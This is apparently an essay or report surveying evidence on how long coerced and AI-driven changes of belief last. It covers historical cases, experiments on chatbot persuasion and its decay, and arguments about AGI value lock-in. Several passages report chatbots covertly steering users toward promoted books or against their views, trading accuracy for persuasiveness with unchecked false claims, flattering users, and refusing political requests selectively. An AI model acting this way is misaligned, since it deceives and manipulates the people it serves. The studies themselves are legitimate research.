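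Turkey has better data than Iran, and its government promoted Islam with far less force. Çokgezen's *Can the State make you More Religious?* uses the World Values Survey to follow Turkish Muslims from 2002, when a pro-Islamist party came to power, to 2018. Belief in God, mosque attendance and trust in the clergy all fell. Compulsion in Iran has clearly failed to produce a devout population. It has probably also turned some people away from Islam, but nobody can say how many.

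### German Americans who assimilated faster

Fouka's later paper, *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (2019), found that German immigrants in the United States responded to hostility during the First World War by trying to look more American. Americans forced German neighbours to buy war bonds or kiss the flag, and a mob in Illinois lynched a German named Robert Prager. The finding is one of the best counterexamples to the idea that hostility makes minorities cling to their identity.

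German immigrants' sons were given less German first names during World War I, and an index of how German the names were fell as much between 1917 and 1920 as in the previous ten years. Part of the change came from less assimilated families going back to Germany, but about half of it remained in a comparison of brothers born before and after 1917. Names changed more in states with more reported attacks. In four states with suitable records, German petitions for citizenship more than doubled. Some adults changed their own names, including George Washington Ochs, who told a court that the surname Oakes would spare his sons hostility.

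The same group therefore seems to have assimilated faster under harassment and more slowly under a school ban. Fouka's explanation is that much of the harassment was conditional. Mobs went after people who seemed disloyal, so taking an American name or buying a war bond could make someone somewhat safer. The school ban applied to every child, however patriotic the parents were, so a family gained nothing by conforming.

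The two studies also measured different people at different times. Parents in 1917 were frightened and choosing names that strangers would hear, while the men in the school study named their children years later, when the danger had mostly passed. Germans in Michigan and Kentucky had lived through the war too, so the school study measures only what the ban added to the general pressure to assimilate.

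Some of the wartime assimilation may have been for show. Heavily German areas voted against Franklin Roosevelt in 1936 and 1940, largely because they feared another war with Germany. But American names and citizenship probably made it easier for the next generation to blend in, regardless of how sincerely they were adopted.

### Schools in France and Catalonia

French schooling in the nineteenth century is a clearer success for the state. Only about a tenth of the population spoke French at the time of the Revolution. In *Schools, Language, and Nations*, Blanc and Kubo (2021) compared places just above and just below a cutoff that determined how much state schooling they got (a regression discontinuity), and found that the schools spread French at the expense of other languages. The schooling seems to have changed loyalties too, since it was associated with more participation in the Resistance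 and less collaboration during the Second World War. French was also useful, because a Breton farmer's son needed it for almost any job outside his district.

The evidence from Catalonia is less settled. After Franco's dictatorship, the region's schools began to teach in Catalan. VoxEU's *Education, language and identity* presents evidence that this strengthened regional identity and support for Catalanist parties. A reanalysis, *Bilingual Education and Identity*, finds that this result depends heavily on the definition of identity. In its estimates, the reform slightly reduced the share of people who felt only Catalan, and all of the reduction came from people with non-Catalan backgrounds. A modest change in definition made an apparently successful policy look like a possible case of backlash, which is a reason for caution about every study of this kind.

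### Obedience and opposition after Ukraine's famine

Backlash may also stay hidden for decades. Between 1932 and 1934, more than three million people starved to death in Soviet Ukraine. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the famine, but his officials responded to poor harvests by confiscating food and stopping villagers from leaving to look for more. Survivors widely saw the famine as punishment.

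Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, compared 386 Ukrainian districts over the next eight decades to see whether those with more deaths behaved differently. Resentful districts might have suffered more because officials singled them out, so Rozenas and Zhukov used instrumental variables, the method from the Virgin Lands study. They relied on natural factors that helped determine where people starved. The effect of the famine changed direction with Moscow's power to punish:

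| Period | Moscow's power to punish | Behaviour measured | Districts hit harder by the famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Uncertain, under German occupation | Support for Soviet partisans | More opposed to Moscow |
| 1946–58 | Strong | Votes against the official candidate | Less opposed |
| 1987–91 | Crumbling | Anti-Soviet protests | More opposed |
| 2002–14 | Weak | Votes against pro-Russian politicians | More opposed |

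People in hard-hit places also became more reluctant to express anti-Russian views in areas that pro-Russian separatists had recently controlled.

Some of these measures are crude. For the war years, Rozenas and Zhukov counted partisan camps, reasoning that partisans couldn't survive without local help. But a district could also lack camps because it lacked forests, so they adjusted for forest cover and tried other measures. The repeated reversals are more persuasive than any single measure, because a fixed difference between districts can't easily explain why the same places were more loyal in 1950 and less loyal in 1990.

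This is Kuran's preference falsification on a very large scale. Those who had seen the most brutality had the most reason to hide their opinions while the state could still punish them. Their loyalty depended on that threat, but the hostility underneath sustained itself, since most of the protesters of 1990 had been born after the famine.

The same kind of fear affected how men fought. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov's *Fighting for Tyranny* (2023) uses more than 100 million Red Army personnel records from the Second World War. Soldiers from places that had suffered more repression under Stalin were less likely to shirk and more likely to fight to the death, but they won fewer decorations for bravery. They did what the army could check but seem to have shown less initiative.

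### When to expect backlash

In these cases, backlash was most likely when people could see a threat to their identity, still had a community that could organise a response, and had somewhere else to turn. It was also more likely when the state enforced its demands weakly or gave people little reward for conforming.

A law against the German language is plainly aimed at Germans. The new Chinese textbooks, by contrast, promoted the government's views without attacking anybody's religion or language, and most of the shifts they produced were in the intended direction. But a visible threat isn't enough to cause a backlash. East Germany's campaign against the churches was obvious to everyone, and religion still collapsed.

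East German Christians had lost much of the other support that makes resistance possible. Their churches were already weak, and the state controlled the schools, the youth clubs and most careers. Indonesian Muslims had endowed land, donors and teachers, and could open a school within a year. Polish Catholics had a church that answered to Rome. A strong community usually has alternatives because it can build them, but the Turkish reform of 1997 suggests that a government can remove the alternatives while leaving the community in place.

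The evidence on strict enforcement is mixed. Fouka concludes from the research on schools that attainable goals, high rewards and strict enforcement help a state to assimilate a minority. *Popular Backlash to Language Assimilation Regimes*, a dissertation on five groups including the Anglophones of Cameroon and the German speakers of northern Italy, concludes that more severe restrictions provoke more backlash, and that the strength of the backlash also depends on whether the minority is shut out of politics and the economy. These conclusions can both be true, because how much a state demands is separate from how reliably it rewards compliance and punishes refusal. A family may accept a modest demand if obeying opens up good jobs and refusing brings a sure penalty. But a sweeping ban gives people a grievance, and they have no reason to conform if they will be excluded whether or not they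 obey.

All four conditions come from a few cases, mostly the same ones they are supposed to explain. A surprising backlash may also be easier to publish than another null result, which would make backlash look more common than it is. East Germany and Poland both fit the conditions, which is at least a partial check because the studies of language and school policy didn't draw on them.

Strict enforcement also makes backlash harder to detect. In Ukraine's election returns from the 1950s, the districts that had starved appeared to be among the more loyal.

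## How long the effects of AI persuasion last

Researchers can measure private opinion more directly in studies of AI persuasion than in studies of the Ukrainian famine, where they have to infer it from partisan camps and election returns. Researchers on AI persuasion can assign people to conversations at random, ask for their opinions before and after, and ask again months later. The chatbot stops trying to persuade people when the conversation ends, so any shift that remains at the follow-up has lasted without further pressure.

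### Ten months after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far. Adults from an online panel rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

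The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The other persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, and 19 professional canvassers whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

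Compared with the control chat, the debaters moved people by 8.3 percentage points, the tournament winners by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9 and the ordinary workers by 4.7. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, moved them by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had outperformed them. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points, still about four fewer than the AI did.

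In September 2026 the researchers contacted everybody again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people (just over two-thirds of the original participants) rated the same proposals again. Between five and ten months had passed, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Shift right after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
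| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Most of the AI's effect had faded, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, largely because it had started so far ahead. The intervals are too wide for us to be sure that changes of opinion caused by an AI fade more slowly, although the shares in the last column look different.

Hackenburg and colleagues registered the main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, and a third of the participants didn't return for it. However, return rates were the same for AI and human conversations, and the AI's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out. They also point out that people who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so for ten months.

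An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a seventh of their shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest went back to their old opinion. In the second case, fifteen minutes with a chatbot would make a few lasting converts, who might go on to persuade others.

Two points is a small effect, but the effects of political persuasion are usually small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising shifts vote choices. The comparison is loose because opinions on a policy are easier to change than votes.

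A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave everyone another £1 and the same choice. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on this second donation.

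### Follow-ups after one to four months

In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which tailored its replies to their reasons for believing it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that belief in the theory fell by 20 percent on average. The drop was just as large two months later. Even so, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another survey from the end of that year, listed as an open question whether such changes last for months or quickly decay.

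Changes in political opinion have been less durable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. In the first of their three experiments, they followed up with participants one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Participants retained 36 percent of the immediate shift from their first conversation and 42 percent from their second.

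In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than policies. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and then talked for a few minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who talked to a chatbot for the other side moved towards its candidate by up to almost four points. More than a month later, about a third of the shift remained.

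That third comes from an indirect calculation. Lin and colleagues used each person's shift right after the conversation to predict their shift at the follow-up. The slope was 0.34, so people who had moved 10 points kept 3.4 of them on average. If everyone who didn't return went back to their original view, the figure drops to a quarter. Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up gave 26 percent, which was not significantly different from zero.

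Lin and colleagues prefer the slope because the plain comparison easily misses a small effect. In their simulations, where an effect always persisted, the slope detected it 85 percent of the time and the plain comparison 41 percent. But the slope assumes that nothing except the chatbot moved people in the same direction both times. This assumption is reasonable when the first two ratings are about eight minutes apart, though relying on it gives up some of the benefit of random assignment. A quarter to a third is a fair estimate from the evidence.

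A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for 18 weeks after they talked to GPT-3.5, a much older model, about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot argued from consequences, from moral duties, from emotion or with a story. Most of the changes in attitude were still there after a week, but after seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect. When the results for all four kinds of argument were pooled, the change was detectable even at 18 weeks. The thesis found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between the four kinds, so the seven-week result is not good evidence that the effects of stories last longest. Each kind was tested on only a quarter of the sample, so real effects of the other three could easily have been missed.

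The effects of the conspiracy dialogues lasted much better than those of the political ones, possibly because the political arguments met opposition afterwards. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to support a tax rise goes home to the same newspapers and friends as before, many of which will argue against it, whereas someone talked out of a conspiracy theory now agrees with most of the people around him. If so, a change of opinion lasts longer when it brings a person closer to the views of the people around him, as seems to have happened with the Japanese communists. But the conspiracy study also dealt with claims of fact, which evidence can settle more easily than questions of policy, and the follow-ups don't separate the two explanations.

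### How the rate of decay changes

A constant monthly rate of loss doesn't fit both the political studies and the long follow-up. If 34 percent of an effect survived each month, about 0.002 percent would remain after ten months. A 12.9-point shift would shrink to less than a thousandth of a point, but the long follow-up found 1.9 points. For 14 percent to remain after ten months at a constant rate, about 82 percent would have to remain after one month, roughly twice as much as the political studies found.

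So the loss must slow down. One way this could happen is that a conversation has a large temporary effect and a small permanent one. If 14 percent of the shift is permanent and the rest shrinks by 77 percent a month, then after *t* months

share left = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.23^t

Another possibility is that nothing is permanent but the decay keeps getting slower, as it often does when people forget what they have learned. A curve of this kind that fits the same two measurements is

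share left = 0.34 × t^(−0.385)

The three assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 10 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of loss | 34% | 4% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Fast loss, then a permanent remainder | 34% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Loss that keeps slowing | 34% | 22% | 14% | 5% |

The last two rows fit equally well, and two measurements aren't enough to distinguish them. The difference is large for someone worried about value lock-in, because ten years after a single conversation, one predicts a remaining shift of 1.8 points and the other 0.7. A follow-up at three months would help to distinguish them, but it would need a large sample, since the two predictions are only about one point apart on the 100-point scale.

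These numbers also come from different studies. The one-month figures are for GPT-4o and for chatbots that discussed election candidates, while the ten-month figure is for newer models and ten policy proposals. The ten-month figure is also imprecise, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 percent of the original shift. At the top of that range, whatever survived the first month hardly faded afterwards. Even at the bottom, more than a thousand times as much survived as a constant rate of decay would allow, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the decay slows down, though how much of the shift finally remains is uncertain.

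### Many claims, some of them false

The AI's large initial effect seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

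Other techniques that people worry about had smaller effects. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added under half a point. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training specifically for persuasion could matter more. It made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

The 2026 study tested the role of information more directly by limiting the AI to human message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. This doesn't prove that claims are what persuade people, since the short messages differed in other ways too. But the number of claims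 also predicted which human persuaders did well.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A system trained only to change minds might therefore learn to produce many plausible claims, whether or not they are true. In the terms used earlier, this would start as persuasion and end up closer to manipulation, because people can't weigh evidence they can't check during the conversation.

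Not every study supports the emphasis on facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and used the same instruction to supply information. In the first experiment, the instruction gave no overall advantage: it helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. Telling a model to use facts may do little if it already uses plenty of them, but that doesn't explain why the instruction would make GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

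Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with campaign videos. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges by 20 points, and a video raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the conversations took longer than the video, which lasted a minute at most. Still, most people never spend several minutes talking with a campaigner, and a chatbot can have such conversations with everyone at once.

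The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This is surprising because psychologists have generally found that attitudes last longer when people have thought the arguments through, and a 294-word message full of claims every few moments leaves little time for that. The Waterloo thesis suggests a possible reason. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds more, but remembering the argument correctly made no difference. People may keep a conclusion even after they forget how they reached it.

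### From opinions to values

The evidence on whether an AI can change how much people care about things like success, loyalty or fairness is much thinner.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether this can happen when a chatbot recommends nothing. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from an advice forum. In one, a man has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner is happy. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before answering, while the rest read a fixed text by an AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to promote any value or settle the question.

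After talking to a chatbot, people put more weight on personal interests relative to duties and concern for others. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, their shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than that of people who had only read the text. Most of it came from a greater emphasis on achievement and power. All three chatbots shifted people in much the same direction. The difference had disappeared a few minutes later, when everyone handled the third dilemma without AI.

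That looks more like a change in which values were on people's minds than a change in the values themselves. Rahman and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that what a person cares about usually changes over years, whereas what he is thinking about can change in minutes. If he accepts the job during a brief shift, the consequences can still last. Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer effects. In earlier research without AI, the effects of a 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later.

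A smaller experiment seems to show much more persistence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight situations from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the situations with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven people came back after about two weeks.

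| Situations | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts hadn't faded after two weeks and may have grown. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence because a chatbot can tailor its arguments well.

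Regression to the mean is another possible explanation for the shifts. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to move anyway. If someone gives an unusually high rating, partly by chance, the next one will probably be lower. This could also explain why the shifts grew, because people can remember and repeat a rating they gave a few minutes ago but not one from two weeks ago. The steady average for the neutral chatbot is only weak evidence against this explanation, since it combines high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. A cleaner design would have the chatbot push some people away from the middle.

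Even if the shifts are real, they are changes in how participants judged particular situations. Their ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished changed only inconsistently. An experiment could test whether people had internalized a new value by asking them about situations the chatbot never mentioned.

### Repeated conversations

All the follow-ups so far measure how much of the effect remains after one or a few conversations, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up could matter more than how large each one is.

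Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation about the same policy once a month for a year. If each one leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points and these shifts add up, the total is about 23 points, which would turn many opponents into supporters. But if the later conversations mostly repeat earlier arguments, the lasting shift may stay close to 2 points. The measurements of single conversations are compatible with both outcomes, and Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a question for future research.

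The main evidence comes from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with one of four AI models. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After every session, participants rated how firmly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed it.

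Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, report that people tended to keep their initial opinions even after repeated conversations with LLMs, which suggests that convictions are hard to change. The people who were easier to influence trusted AI more, were more agreeable and outgoing, and enjoyed thinking about complicated questions. This last trait probably matters because people who like arguments pay more attention to them.

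The design makes this a weak test of whether persuasion accumulates. The platform encouraged users to challenge the chatbot and demand evidence, which people seldom do so persistently at home. It told the models to point out fallacies in what users wrote, rather than to persuade them of a position. Participants rated how much they themselves had changed, which people often judge poorly. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the final data, and those who stayed for all four sessions may not be typical. The study also had no follow-up after the last session, so it can't show whether any effects lasted after the conversations stopped.

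If someone talks to the same system every week, it hardly matters how slowly the effect would later decay, because the temporary part never has time to disappear. The repeated conversations would maintain the change.

### Influence without a persuasive instruction

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people talk aloud about feminism for around ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Before and afterwards, the 616 participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some talked to a model instructed to hold one of these views, and others to a model with no assigned view. A control group only recorded their own thoughts.

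Even the model with no assigned view moved people 0.37 points, or about 4 percent of the scale, towards thinking that feminism hadn't gone far enough. The model assigned that view moved them 0.96 points. The model assigned the opposing view moved them only 0.38 points in its direction, and it avoided answering objections much more often. The researchers think the model had a leaning of its own and argued better when its instructions agreed with it. Another possibility is that after ten minutes on the subject, people gave the answer that seemed more respectable. The experiment included only one topic and one model, so it can't show which explanation is right.

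Frantzi and colleagues found no association between the model's flattery and actual changes of opinion. The model flattered or avoided challenging nearly everyone, and users liked this and found the model more persuasive for it. How persuasive people found the model was therefore a poor guide to whether it had influenced them.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies they examined. The same was true of 63 percent of human answers to similar questions on Reddit. Their list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would count. The audit also didn't involve real users and can't show whether anybody changed their mind.

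Frantzi and colleagues didn't contact their participants again. If the shift decayed as it did in the political studies, only about half a percentage point would remain after ten months. A leaning in a widely used model would still worry us, even if each shift faded, because users would encounter it repeatedly and on many subjects.

### Daily use, children and behaviour

The longest follow-up ran for ten months and the study of repeated conversations for four weeks. Both are far shorter than years of daily use, and neither includes the trust that builds up when people use a chatbot as a companion or adviser. In most of these experiments, participants talked to an unfamiliar persuader for a few minutes and never again. In the election study, they even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Kelman's identification, in which people adopt a view because of a relationship,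 has therefore had little chance to develop.

Evidence on behaviour is scarce and doesn't always match the evidence on opinions. The American election study measured stated voting intentions rather than votes. Its effect on intentions to vote for Harris was still about 3 points after a month, but there was no sign of a lasting effect on support for Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which conversations full of information changed opinions most but were less effective at getting people to take political action. The donation experiment is the best test of lasting behaviour so far, and its effect had disappeared within five months. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a minor decision, and the result might be different for a habit such as going to church.

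The biggest gap in the research concerns children. The large experiments recruited adults, most of whom already had opinions to return to afterward. In East Germany, the loss of religion lasted because it passed to a generation that had never been religious. To find out whether AI could have a similar effect, researchers would have to follow children who grew up with a slanted tutor or companion, compare them with others years after they had stopped using it, and learn what they passed on. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests starting modestly, by testing whether people whom an AI has persuaded go on to influence anyone else.

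## Does the historical record carry over to AI?

History covers much longer periods than the studies of AI persuasion do, and Russia's return to Orthodoxy suggests a reassuring argument:

1. Coerced changes of values fade or backfire once the pressure ends.
2. A change of values caused by AI would be like a coerced one.
3. So it wouldn't last.

The argument also takes for granted that the pressure will end.

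### Coerced changes that lasted

The first premise, that coerced changes of belief don't last once the pressure ends, holds for the American prisoners who came home from Korea and, judging by what they call themselves, for most Russians. But in East Germany, the Virgin Lands and most of Japan, the change lasted after the pressure ended.

The length of the pressure doesn't explain the difference, since the Soviet campaign lasted about seventy years and the East German one about forty. It seems to matter more that Russians could return to a church that represented their nation, while East Germans had no such church. A more defensible premise is that coerced changes fade when a community still holds the old belief and people gain something by rejoining it. AI-driven changes might meet that condition in some cases but not others.

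The famous cases aren't a fair sample either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. When a belief dies out completely, nobody is left to revive it, so a list of dramatic revivals makes coercion look weaker than it was.

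### How AI influence differs from coercion

The second premise is even harder to defend. A threat gives people no reason to believe a claim, so once the threat is gone, nothing supports the belief it was meant to produce. An AI can give reasons, which may keep convincing people after the conversation ends. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots with different instructions argued with people about conspiracy theories. The chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less persuasive than the others. One that only supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief in the theories by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version.

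Persuasion by chatbots resembles Proast's scheme without the fines, because people go to chatbots by choice. But the prisoners in Korea also heard many arguments, and they rejected the ones they could check against memory. We should therefore expect arguments to work best on subjects people know little about, whether or not the arguments are good.

AI influence can also go unnoticed, and people don't react against pressure they haven't noticed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered people towards promoted books. Afterwards, only 9.5 percent of those whose chatbot had concealed its aim correctly identified the steering. When labels marked the sponsored books, 35 percent did. Most people who had decided to keep their book still kept it after the researchers explained what had happened. Because their choice survived learning about the sponsor, this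 looks more like persuasion than manipulation, though some may have stuck with the book because they had already chosen it.

It is less clear whether noticing an attempt at persuasion helps people resist it. *Just the Facts* reports that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. The estimated reduction was 1.8 points, but it could have been as much as 6, over half of the usual effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings reduced persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 people. So hiding the attempt probably gives a persuader some advantage in politics.

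Stealth limits how much a chatbot can persuade, though. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to a chatbot platform and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, some used an ordinary chatbot, while the others used one secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The second group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 51st percentile. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved people by 0.36, enough to reach the 64th. The covert chatbot argued well when it had the chance, but the subject seldom came up.

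A third difference is how much time an AI can spend with each person, including children. East German schools and youth clubs filled much of a child's day, but one adult had to deal with a whole class. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, argues that the shortage of personal attention has always limited persuasion. Advertisements rarely change people's minds, but a spouse or close friend may do so often, partly because of the hours they spend together. An AI tutor or companion could supply those hours at almost no cost. Nobody has yet measured how that much contact would affect a child's values.

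An AI can also tailor its arguments to the person it is talking to. Soviet lecturers attacked holy water and Noah's ark because they had one script for everybody, whereas a chatbot can ask a believer why she believes and respond to her reasons. Deployed systems already vary their political answers with the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six of them by giving the supposed user a random political identity. Claude, for example, refused to discuss political questions with most users but discussed them with conservatives more often, though it didn't agree with conservatives more.

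In the experiments on British policy issues, tailoring added less than half a point to persuasion. It may matter more for making influence hard to see. Everyone in a Soviet town could read the same pamphlet and mock it together, but private conversations with a chatbot leave no common text. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about censorship, noting that outsiders can find and count deleted posts but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal.

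The last difference applies mainly to states. Suppressed religions survived in homes because officials couldn't place an informer in every one. Software that reads messages and transcribes speech could bring states much closer to watching every home, which would make the pressure more coercive than before.

A state could also use AI to keep people from finding out how many others agree with them. In Kuran's model, a regime falls when people see enough of their neighbours protesting. Liu and colleagues gave ten models requests that differed only in their political details, and found that Chinese-developed models refused most often when a request would help people act together. They did this even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. People who rely on such an assistant to write leaflets and plan meetings would find it harder to start a protest.

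But AI might also help a persecuted group. Japan's hidden Christians chanted prayers they no longer understood, because they had no priests and few books. A model on a hidden laptop could have translated the prayers and taught children their meaning.

Because of these differences, history is a poor reason to expect AI-driven changes of belief to fade. But the differences aren't evidence that such changes would last.

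### Why the influence may stay limited

The measured effects of AI persuasion fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about a seventh of the original shift remained ten months later. The other reasons for reassurance depend on competition, exposure and choice.

Rival AI systems don't all favor the same views, so a user who distrusts one can ask another. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied slightly more often with the China-critical ones. Some developers also resist foreign influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly because French officials had exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading it.

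But people may not want to. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which people evaluated four AI systems and then chose between them, with rewards for accuracy. Republicans and Democrats still chose differently, and people tended to stay with the system they had picked before. In a standard choice model, the estimated effect of having picked a system before would multiply the odds of picking it again by about six when the systems were unnamed and by about ten when they were named. The researchers then simulated what happens when companies train on feedback from such users, and found that the systems can drift apart politically.

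Such competition makes it less likely that one set of values will take over everywhere. It offers less protection to people who keep hearing from their own side's chatbot that they're right.

A company caught manipulating its users would also risk losing them. That is a real deterrent, but it depends on someone noticing, and most of the people with the promoted books hadn't. Most of them also didn't change their minds when they learned the truth. An adult in an open market can switch to another chatbot, but a pupil can't switch tutors if the school requires a particular one, and nobody can easily switch to a system the government has blocked.

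### If the pressure never ends

All the historical rebounds began when somebody lost the power to keep up the pressure. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could one day prevent such a loss of power. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They define global value lock-in as a state in which the values of everyone with power have narrowed to a small part of the range that once seemed possible, and are very unlikely to move outside it for at least millions of years.

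They first argue that a digital mind could keep answering questions about what the founders wanted, whereas written constitutions leave gaps that later generations fill in their own way. Keeping several copies would protect it from decay. If each of three copies of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of damage, and the system goes by the majority, the chance of an error is about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent.

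Next, the institution needs officials who stay loyal. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, judges and police, and the institution could regularly compare them with a fresh copy of the original. Finally, it needs enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues go through the main things that have brought down earlier regimes or changed their values, and suggest how AGI might remove each:

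| Source of change | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese policy | Medicine could stop ageing, or AI systems that don't age could rule |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | One side would already be too strong for an invention to help its rivals |
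| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers |

Some of these causes may matter less than they seem. Finnveden and colleagues mention an estimate that dictators would on average stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

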